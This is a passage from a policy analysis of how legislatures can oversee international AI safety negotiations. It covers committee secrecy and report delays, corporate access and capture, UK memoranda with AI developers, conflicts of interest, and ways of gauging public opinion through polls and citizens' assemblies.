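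In Canada, a partial disclosure caused confusion. The secure committee reported in June 2024 that some parliamentarians had been "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign interference, but it could not publish their names. After two party leaders read the full report, Elizabeth May said she was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh said he was more alarmed. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused the necessary clearance because he thought it would restrict what he could say. A judge-led inquiry reported the following January that it had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament. In the seven months between the two reports, the public could not tell which members were under suspicion or how strong the evidence was.

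A secure committee following AI talks should therefore have an agreed way to raise the alarm. It might say publicly, without identifying any model, that ministers had not shown it enough to judge whether a testing agreement worked. That would reveal little to an adversary and give other committees a reason to press ministers.

### The Russia report and other delays

The British committee's reports can also arrive too late to influence events. It sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019 and expected him to clear it before Parliament dissolved for the election. He cleared it on 13 December, the day after the vote. Parliament did not appoint a new committee until July 2020. That committee published the report on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it.

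Hackers posted the stolen trade papers on Reddit four days after the report reached Johnson. MPs and voters went through an election with Russian interference without having been able to read Parliament's report on the subject. There is no evidence that Johnson delayed the report because of the papers, and his office said clearance was following its normal course.

The report on Iran took even longer. The ISC finished it in November 2023, but officials were still checking facts and requesting cuts when Parliament dissolved in May 2024. The committee's members lost their posts, and Parliament did not replace them until December. The report came out in July 2025, 20 months after the ISC finished it. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords, has said that "12 months is an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. At that rate, a report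 on an AI agreement that took 20 months to come out would be about five generations out of date.

A fixed deadline for clearance would help. If the prime minister had to request cuts within, say, 20 working days, the committee could publish everything else while it and the prime minister argued about those cuts. Parliament could also keep a temporary committee in place after an election until it appointed new members. Both changes would probably require amending the 2013 Act.

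The ISC has recently taken on a different role that could also be useful, which is deciding what to cut from government documents on national security grounds. On 4 February 2026 the Commons passed a humble address demanding documents about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) agreed a process with the Cabinet Office for considering the papers, and on 5 March it approved a proposed cut to one of them. By May it had made final decisions on national security cuts to 337 documents, according to Paul in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*. The committee also complained that ministers were removing other material "far too broadly" and withholding documents without authority.

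MPs could use the same method to request papers on the Manchester Compact. The ISC, rather than ministers alone, would decide which passages had to stay secret. The motion on Mandelson allowed cuts to protect national security or international relations, and ministers could claim that almost any negotiating paper affected international relations. For the Compact, MPs would have to define that ground more narrowly, perhaps by protecting only positions that the government had not yet shown to other countries.

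## Company influence on negotiators and on committees

Companies sometimes gain access to negotiations that secrecy rules close to legislators. In 2009 the Office of the US Trade Representative showed 42 people draft internet rules from ACTA, the anti-piracy treaty that MEPs later rejected. All 42 had signed confidentiality agreements, and they included staff of Google, eBay and News Corporation, along with a few people from public-interest groups. The office refused to give the drafts to the public, citing national security.

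Those officials may well have needed the advice. The worry is company capture, which can develop because officials depend on a company's information, people move between it and the government, or it provides money or gets a seat at the talks.

### Telling access from capture

Critics often treat a meeting between a minister and a chief executive as proof of capture. It proves only access.

| | What it means | What would show it |
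|---|---|---|
| Access | A company can put its case to the people who decide | Meeting records, guest lists, memoranda |
| Influence | The outcome differs from what it would have been without the company | Drafts from before and after the contact, and an explanation of the change |
| Capture | A public body regularly favours companies when their interests conflict with the public's | A run of decisions against the body's own aims or expert advice, and evidence that companies worked for them |

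Influence can improve an agreement. If engineers persuade officials that nobody can diagnose an AI incident within an hour, the negotiators will probably settle on a more realistic deadline. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore set a demanding standard for alleging capture. The critic has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry acted to bring this about.

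Some company influence doesn't show up in a draft. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape the problems that officials think about. A committee is unlikely to detect this by comparing texts. It would have to ask which subjects were never negotiated and who had wanted them included.

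### Britain's memoranda with AI companies

By March 2026 the British government had signed AI memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, according to *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from the AI minister. The science department, DSIT, signed the three with leading model developers before the government abolished it. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025), followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025).

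| Company and date | Testing and safety research | Public services and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | AI tools for online government services; data on how people use Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | A possible new programme for sharing technical information | Uses in justice, defence, security and education; possible work on data centres |
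| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI; information on signs of accelerating progress | Gemini for government departments; a version for English schools; scientific tools for researchers |

All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind's is the most specific, since it lasts 36 months and is the only one to promise AISI priority access to models, but it doesn't define "priority" or promise access before release.

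The memoranda cover safety testing alongside investment and software for public services. A department that wants a company to build data centres may find it harder to complain when the company delays a test. Google DeepMind's text partly addresses this by stating that the memorandum will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's have a similar but shorter clause. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, a project that Anthropic describes as building on its memorandum. That is a clear commercial benefit from a relationship that also covers safety research, although it doesn't show that the memorandum was the deciding factor.

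Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the OpenAI deal "very thin on detail" and asked what public data the company would receive, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, answered for ministers, telling Parliament that the memorandum gives OpenAI no access to public data and commits no public spending. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, objected more broadly that such deals tie public services to American companies until the government can no longer regulate those companies freely. The danger is plausible, but it would come more from later contracts than from the memoranda, which either side can ignore.

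Written questions have produced little information about safety. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (*Google*, 2025). In January 2026 another member asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had from Google DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He used the same words in March about xAI's Grok (Narayan, 2026). Yet in October he publicly named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a model under test, so ministers can evidently disclose some information about testing when they want to.

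Another question in March asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three developers. The answer, also in Parallel Parliament, named no measures but disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of weaknesses that AISI helped to find before release. This is better evidence of value than anything in the memoranda.

DSIT had written tighter terms for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an organisation with much less power. The institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) allowed the department's AI regulation team to request information about its research project, and to leave with a month's notice if the institute significantly failed to meet its commitments. None of the three company memoranda has an equivalent clause. AISI's access to models is specific enough for similar terms, although a broad partnership is harder to define than a single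 research project.

Australia signed its own memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, the day its prime minister met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials' briefing for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), became public that June under freedom of information law. The first of the government's aims it listed was encouraging Anthropic to invest in Australia. In a later release, the department withheld several consecutive pages under exemptions that protect commercially valuable information and material received in confidence (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). A British committee could ask for the equivalent briefing once a memorandum is signed, when the government no longer has a bargaining position to protect.

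### Why negotiators need the companies

Governments often learn about new dangers from the companies that create them. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly explored reviving US-China talks on an AI emergency channel before the May 2026 summit because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. Outsiders also struggle to test a model's safeguards properly without the company's help. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details from OpenAI and Anthropic.

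Companies can also hold talks when governments find it awkward to do so. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. Their proposals fed into discussions around a UN Security Council meeting and the Bletchley summit, according to TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*, which reproduces a Financial Times report. One participant argued that nobody could set international standards without agreement among these groups.

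Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them help settle the terms. A developer knows better than any official how long its engineers need to understand an incident, though it also benefits from a longer reporting deadline. Officials can ask for the facts in writing, have AISI check them where possible, and then choose the deadline themselves.

AISI is in a more delicate position because developers give it access voluntarily. Westminster Brief records that ministers have told Parliament the institute gets early access because developers respect it. If so, its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says that OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an AISI research programme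 with more than £27 million in funding. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for either reason, but a committee that relies on it to check companies' claims should know about the voluntary access and the funding.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit and helped create the taskforce that became AISI. He also wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda include promises to support. He stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, and on 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced him as managing director of international affairs. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would be part of a policy team of 70 and lead the company's work with governments outside North America.

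Matt Clifford planned to go on chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research and buys a commercial licence from Anthropic. Anthropic and ARIA both said that Clifford had no part in their dealings, and nobody has alleged that he acted improperly, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

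On 4 September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister that the two jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal, in which the person stays out of the decisions concerned. Clifford decided to resign two days later. Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee then asked six more questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) and complained that the department had not told it about the resignation directly.

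The science minister answered Onwurah on 18 September. According to McDonald (2026), officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. He would remain chair until 6 November under stricter rules, which barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest.

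Within three weeks, the committees had a timeline, the terms of the safeguards and a promise of a review, and their pressure probably contributed to the resignation. But officials had known for a month before Parliament or the public found out. In the letter, McDonald described the original assessment but did not supply it, answer the question about the limits of recusal, or set conditions for the period after 6 November.

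For international negotiations, Clifford's earlier jobs matter more than his role at ARIA. He knew where governments had disagreed at Bletchley and how Britain had sought access to companies' models. Much of that knowledge is now out of date, but contacts last longer. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that American lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying for connections as well as expertise.

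Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, has also taken a job at Anthropic. The committee that then advised former ministers on new appointments wrote in its *Advice letter* that the Cabinet Office was not aware of any specific information from his time in office that would now give the company an unfair advantage. But the committee added that it was hard to show that everything he had known was out of date. It also recognised a "reasonable concern" about unfair access and influence, and noted that his role would not include advice on specific British policies. The government has benefited from people moving in the other direction, since AISI recruited some of its senior scientists from the companies it tests. A permanent ban on returning to those companies would make such people much harder to hire.

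### Executives in Beijing and cleared trade advisers

Trump took more than a dozen executives to his summit with Xi in May 2026, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and a senior executive from Meta. Most came from companies with business problems to resolve in China, and Nvidia had struggled to get permission to sell its H200 AI chips there, according to Khaleej Times' *Apple, Boeing, Citi, Tesla, Meta, Nvidia bosses join Trump's China trip* (2026). Chinese television showed the executives entering the hall where the two delegations were meeting. Swissinfo's *Los grandes empresarios de EE. UU. se sientan en la mesa* called their presence unusual for talks of this kind.

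Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and that the H200 had also come up, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). His trade representative said chip export controls were not discussed. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little movement on chips or AI models, despite Huang's presence. The trip is therefore strong evidence that Huang had access to the negotiators, but only weak evidence that he influenced them.

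There is still reason to be uneasy about which companies were present. The Los Angeles Times reported that at the first official US-China AI talks, in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Beijing has wanted a concession on those controls in return for cooperation on safety, and a chip company stands to gain from one. Anthropic, whose model had prompted the renewed interest in talks, was not on the list of companies.

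Musk, Jeff Bezos and the heads of OpenAI and Google were due to attend the White House dinner for Xi in September, according to Wang (2026) in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*. CNA's *What corporate China’s absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says* (2026) reports that Xi brought economic officials but not China's business leaders. Congress could ask the Treasury which executives attended which sessions in Beijing and what they requested, without asking what the two presidents said.

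Companies have a more formal role in American trade negotiations. Under the Trade Act of 1974, officials consult advisory committees whose cleared members can read confidential proposals. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 566 members, 85% of them from companies or trade associations. The committees must send Congress a report on each finished agreement, so they leave a record. Their membership can also become less one-sided, as in 1999, when a federal court ordered the government to add environmental representatives to two committees that advised on wood and paper.

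Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate's trade subcommittee, objected to the trade advisers' access in 2012, during talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries. He complained that most of Congress did not know the details of the talks, while representatives of companies such as Halliburton and Comcast did. The 2015 trade law gave every member of Congress the right to read negotiating texts. Neither that right nor the advisory system is likely to cover the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because it has not so far aimed at a trade agreement. Officials can consult companies informally instead, which leaves Congress with less to inspect.

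### Company bills, campaign money and funded staff

Companies also try to shape what legislators want from a negotiation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to a Next Web report, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

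Such a bill could affect diplomacy even though it concerns domestic law. The Manchester Compact calls for independent experts to check companies' safety work. If Congress decided that anyone could evaluate a model without a licence, American negotiators would probably resist a stricter international rule.

Interest groups of all kinds give legislators drafts, and an expert draft can save a small staff weeks of work. How much of the draft ends up in the bill shows how much influence the group had. In 2013 the New York Times compared a House bill on financial derivatives with Citigroup's recommendations and found that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected them. Journalists can make the same comparison for AI only if they have the company's draft, and they have Anthropic's because somebody leaked it.

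Money from the AI industry supports candidates on more than one side of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Donors tend to back people who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation is little proof that the donation influenced it. There is better evidence that donations buy access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with 191 congressional offices. When a campaign group told an office that the people seeking a meeting were donors, senior figures made themselves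 available three to four times as often.

In Britain, companies can support all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. Microsoft and several large accounting firms have helped pay for the secretariat of the group on AI. These groups cannot summon witnesses or demand papers, but they arrange meetings and publish reports that a casual reader could mistake for a select committee's. The groups must register benefits worth more than £1,500 a year from a single source.

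Congress also accepts staff whose salaries come from outside. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that placed six AI fellows in congressional offices. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was paying for fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows bring knowledge that many offices could not otherwise afford, but funders could have an effect without giving them instructions, by choosing people who already share a certain view of AI.

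Safety philanthropies should face the same questions as companies. They usually have no model to sell, which is an important difference, but they have policy goals. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was an official sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The centre's director had co-founded a company that tests AI models, and gave up his stake after critics objected. A committee that relied entirely on staff funded by these philanthropies might hear a lot about loss of control but very little about jobs or discrimination.

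### Remedies

**Equal access to texts** is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. If officials show a draft or proposal to any company, they should give it to the lead committee on the same day, under the same confidentiality rules. This resembles the EU court's ruling that the Council should have given Parliament the drafts it had already sent to Tanzania. Officials could still withhold a text from both companies and legislators. The rule would not cover conversations, so officials should also record which companies they consulted and on which questions.

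**Declaring interests** also takes little effort. MPs already register outside income, and committees should extend the practice to witnesses, advisers and borrowed staff, asking about funding from companies, investors and philanthropies over the previous few years. Declarations help members decide how much weight to give the advice, though they don't remove bias. Parliament would have learned of the overlap in Clifford's jobs sooner if the department had published its assessment in August.

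**Balanced witness panels** require more than equal numbers from each sector. A panel with two companies, two academics and two charities can still be lopsided if the academics depend on company computing power and one philanthropy funds both charities. Balance also requires the companies to attend. Google and OpenAI declined to attend a 2025 evidence session on copyright, and Onwurah had to send them written questions, according to Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI*. All the companies invited to the October 2026 hearing attended. For the Compact, members should hear from people who would use the safety information, such as hospital security teams, as well as those who would supply it.

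Independent technical staff would do most to reduce dependence on company information. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year, but stopped funding it in 1995. A British committee monitoring the Compact could manage with three or four specialists who have security clearance and no financial ties to developers. It would struggle to match industry salaries, so the realistic option might be to second staff from universities and have them declare how their research is funded. Companies could then brief the committee as often as they liked, because the specialists would recognise incomplete answers.

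**Cooling-off periods** work best when they are short and specific. American law bars officials who worked on certain trade or treaty negotiations from using confidential information to advise anyone else on those negotiations for a year after leaving. The rule covers treaties that need the Senate's consent and trade talks under particular legislation, so it would probably not cover a non-binding deal on AI. Britain could write a similar restriction into the contracts of everyone working on the Compact, whatever its legal form. The restriction should last until at least a year after the Manchester summit, since an official who left in spring 2027 could otherwise be advising a developer before leaders met. A much longer ban would add little protection, because most technical knowledge about frontier models will be out of date by then.

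## How committees bring public opinion into negotiations

Companies can pay staff to follow a negotiation for months, but most voters lack the time and information to do the same. Committees can still find out what voters want through polls, calls for evidence, hearings, petitions and citizens' assemblies. Some of these attract mainly people who already care about the subject, and the methods that avoid this usually cost more.

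### What polls can tell a negotiator

Most people in Britain and the United States want tighter control over AI. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Britain, an Opinium poll in September found that 69% of adults wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. In the same poll, 37% would pause the most powerful systems until safeguards improved and 18% would stop developing them, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

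Poll answers change when a question mentions the downside of caution. Four American polls describe that downside differently. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports one, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another. YouGov conducted the third for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media, which advocate cooperation. Goddard (2026) summarises the fourth, a Politico poll, in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

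| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| YouGov, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the AI race as soon as possible? | 85% chose working with China |
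| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Make companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | More than 2,000 US adults | Is it acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk? | Split |

Respondents to the Fox News question could choose caution without accepting that the United States would fall behind. Politico's respondents had to accept that possibility, and the large majority disappeared. An American negotiator who had seen only the first three results might badly overestimate what voters would put up with. The YouGov result also needs care because the question was about preventing catastrophes. In a survey on relations with China in general, only a little over half of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor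 Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

Britons seem more willing to accept the drawbacks of slower AI development. Public First polled over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that 53% of Britons would accept falling behind in return for safety. By contrast, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

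Answers to questions about trust depend even more on wording. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, more people chose the technology industry (28%) than the states (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, offered a list that included scientific bodies, companies came fourth.

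For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Respondents who did choose an option most often picked multinational and public-private partnerships, which is mildly encouraging for an international agreement. But the question was about running AI systems rather than regulating them, and many respondents evidently had no firm view.

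Campaign groups also commission polls. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in 2025 and found that 60% would ban "smarter-than-human" AI and 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on regulation. ControlAI, which wants such a ban, partnered with YouGov on the polling, according to its *2025 Poll Results* (2025). A committee should read the full questionnaire before quoting a sponsored poll, although a sponsor's interest doesn't make a result wrong. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a better example, because most of its policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. At least 82% of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed still agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control.

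Few people vote on the subject, however. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered American voters said they cared about. People who rarely think about a subject may change their minds once a deal has drawbacks or a party leader attacks it. Polls also provide little detail about the terms voters want. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but it did not ask which rules. A negotiator can learn from such polls that voters want limits and outside checks, but not whether a developer should report an incident within 24 hours or 72.

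### Calls for evidence, petitions and campaigns

An open call for evidence takes a committee little effort and can produce detail that polls lack. Anyone can reply, but replies tend to come from organisations that watch for such calls and from individuals with strong views. Hearings draw on an even narrower group because the committee chooses the witnesses. The political scientist Marc Geddes studied the people who gave evidence to Commons committees in 2013–14 and found that about three-quarters were men.

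AI developers and safety charities would volunteer evidence to a committee inquiry into the Manchester Compact, but the committee would have to seek out the nurses or bank customers who would suffer if an AI agent disabled a hospital or emptied an account. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which supports parliaments around the world, recommended in 2023 that MPs use surveys, public meetings and site visits, and give priority to groups that AI might harm most.

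Petitions show that some people care about an issue, but not how many others disagree. The British government replies to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider those with 100,000 for debate. A petition for an urgent citizens' assembly on AI closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. The low number probably reflects poor publicity more than public opinion. UK Parliament can also use petition pages to inform the public, as it did in 2021 when it used one to tell readers about a committee's report on climate policy and when the government had to reply.

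Campaigns often work better when they approach legislators directly. By December 2025 ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Messages from constituents can also change votes. In an experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, constituents phoned some of Michigan's state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

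It is hard to tell whether a large campaign has broad public support. In 2014 the European Commission asked the public about the part of TTIP, the proposed EU-US trade agreement, that would have let foreign investors sue governments before private tribunals. It received nearly 150,000 replies, but about 97% came through campaign websites that supplied the answers. Some campaigns are fraudulent. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments American regulators received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. The broadband industry had funded 8.5 million of them, and one student had submitted 7.7 million opposing the industry's position.

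AI can now write a different letter for every supposed sender, so checking for identical wording is no longer much protection against fake letters. A committee can still consider the arguments in such letters, but it should commission a poll if it wants to know how many people agree with them.

### Climate Assembly UK

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Six Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019 to consider how Britain should cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050.

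Parliament wrote to about 30,000 addresses to recruit members for Climate Assembly UK. A fifth of the addresses were in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to respond. 1,748 recipients said they were willing to take part, and a computer selected 110 of them who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home and concern about climate change. All but two attended, according to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*. Matching members by concern matters because people who volunteer to discuss a subject usually worry about it more than others do. The organisers included a few extra people with little concern about the climate.

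The 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. They received £150 a weekend plus expenses, and heard from 47 speakers. The total cost was £560,000, or about £5,200 per member. The Commons paid £120,000, and two foundations paid £220,000 each but had no say in the content. Afterwards, 78% of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, and 6% disagreed.

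The assembly's report ran to 556 pages, according to Carbon Brief's *How the climate assembly says the UK should reach net zero*. Members wanted higher taxes for people who fly more often and further, an end to sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–35, and more wind and solar power. They also wanted the costs to be shared fairly across the country.

Ministers praised the climate assembly and promised a point-by-point response, then dropped the promise, according to the House of Commons' *Climate Assembly UK* (2021). The business department said that it was using the findings as evidence for several strategies and that many recommendations matched government policy (BEIS's *Written evidence submitted by the Department of Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*). That doesn't show that the assembly changed anything, because ministers were already consulting on an earlier end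 to petrol and diesel car sales while it was meeting. They also went against its recommendations on flying by proposing a cut in air passenger duty, as edie's *UK Government ‘not taking the public’s views on net-zero transition into account’* reports.

Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, judged the discussions to be very good and the assembly highly valuable. They say its influence was limited because the report was too long, the committees had no clear plan for using it, and the 2019 election had replaced many of the MPs who commissioned the assembly. Few members of the public knew the assembly existed. Scotland's climate assembly had one clear advantage, because the law gave ministers six months to respond to its 81 recommendations, according to the Scottish Government.

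### Citizens' panels on AI

The closest equivalent for an AI negotiation took place alongside the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited 11 people by lottery for a "People's Panel on AI", whose members followed public events around the summit. The panel called for a global governing body that would include citizens as well as governments and experts. It was too small to represent the country, and no parliamentary committee had asked for its advice.

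Belgium ran a larger panel in 2024, when it held the presidency of the EU's Council. The government brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in Brussels to discuss the future of AI in the EU, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals. The organisers published these in February 2026, alongside a survey of 734 residents (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy were among the main worries.

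No parliament has yet received advice on AI diplomacy from a citizens' assembly. North Rhine-Westphalia's citizens' assembly presented its report to the president of the state parliament in June 2026, but the report was about care for older people and included a chatbot among its proposals (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026)). The Irish parliament's AI committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025 and was still asking for one six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

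### Whether committees speak for the public

Legislators often say they represent the public better than ministers do. They have a reasonable case, since committees include opposition parties and take evidence in public. But the members of the Lords treaty committee are unelected, and Commons committees reflect each party's share of seats rather than votes. In 2024 Labour won 63% of the seats with about 34% of the vote.

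Politicians can also be wrong about what voters think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) compared American state politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with polling on the same issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, and Republicans did so by more. The views of people who contact a politician are not a reliable measure of what other voters think.

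Before a budget vote in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent half of the state's 70 representatives poll results from their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. A committee therefore has a good claim to speak for the public when it has measured public opinion. If it has not, its main advantage over ministers is that it hears from more than one party.

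### The risk of asking too early

Public consultation can commit a government to a position before it knows what the other side will offer. The TTIP consultation had some of this effect. The Commission had paused talks on investor tribunals while it consulted, and in July 2015 MEPs demanded a different system. That November the Commission proposed a public investment court instead. The proposal addressed a real objection in Europe, but the US government was sceptical, so it probably made a deal harder to reach.

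Voters may also prefer national advantage to an agreement that would make everyone safer. The Politico results suggest this is a serious risk in the United States. But people don't necessarily abandon a treaty after hearing about its possible drawbacks. The University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage, yet 74% supported the treaty in the end.

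Committees can reduce both risks by asking about aims early and leaving specific terms until later.

| Stage | Channel that suits it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Citizens' panel, poll, open call for evidence | Which dangers matter most, and what people would give up to reduce them |
| Rounds | Hearings with people who would rely on the agreement | What would make it work in practice |
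| Draft text | Short call for evidence if the text is public, or a second meeting of the panel | Whether the wording meets the aims |
| Signature and ratification | Petitions and constituency campaigns | Whether to accept the result |
| Implementation | Hearings and a permanent call for evidence | What has gone wrong and what to change |

For the Manchester Compact, a full assembly would be too slow. Climate Assembly UK took almost 15 months from announcement to report, partly because of the pandemic. At that pace, an assembly announced in January 2027 would report about four months after the summit. A panel of 60 people meeting for three weekends in the spring could report by the summer. It would cost about £155,000 at Climate Assembly UK's average cost per member per weekend, though fixed costs and inflation would raise this. The committee should pay for it with public money, since AI companies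 and safety philanthropies both have a stake in the answers. It should also ask ministers to agree in advance to reply to each recommendation before the summit.

### Consulting without revealing positions

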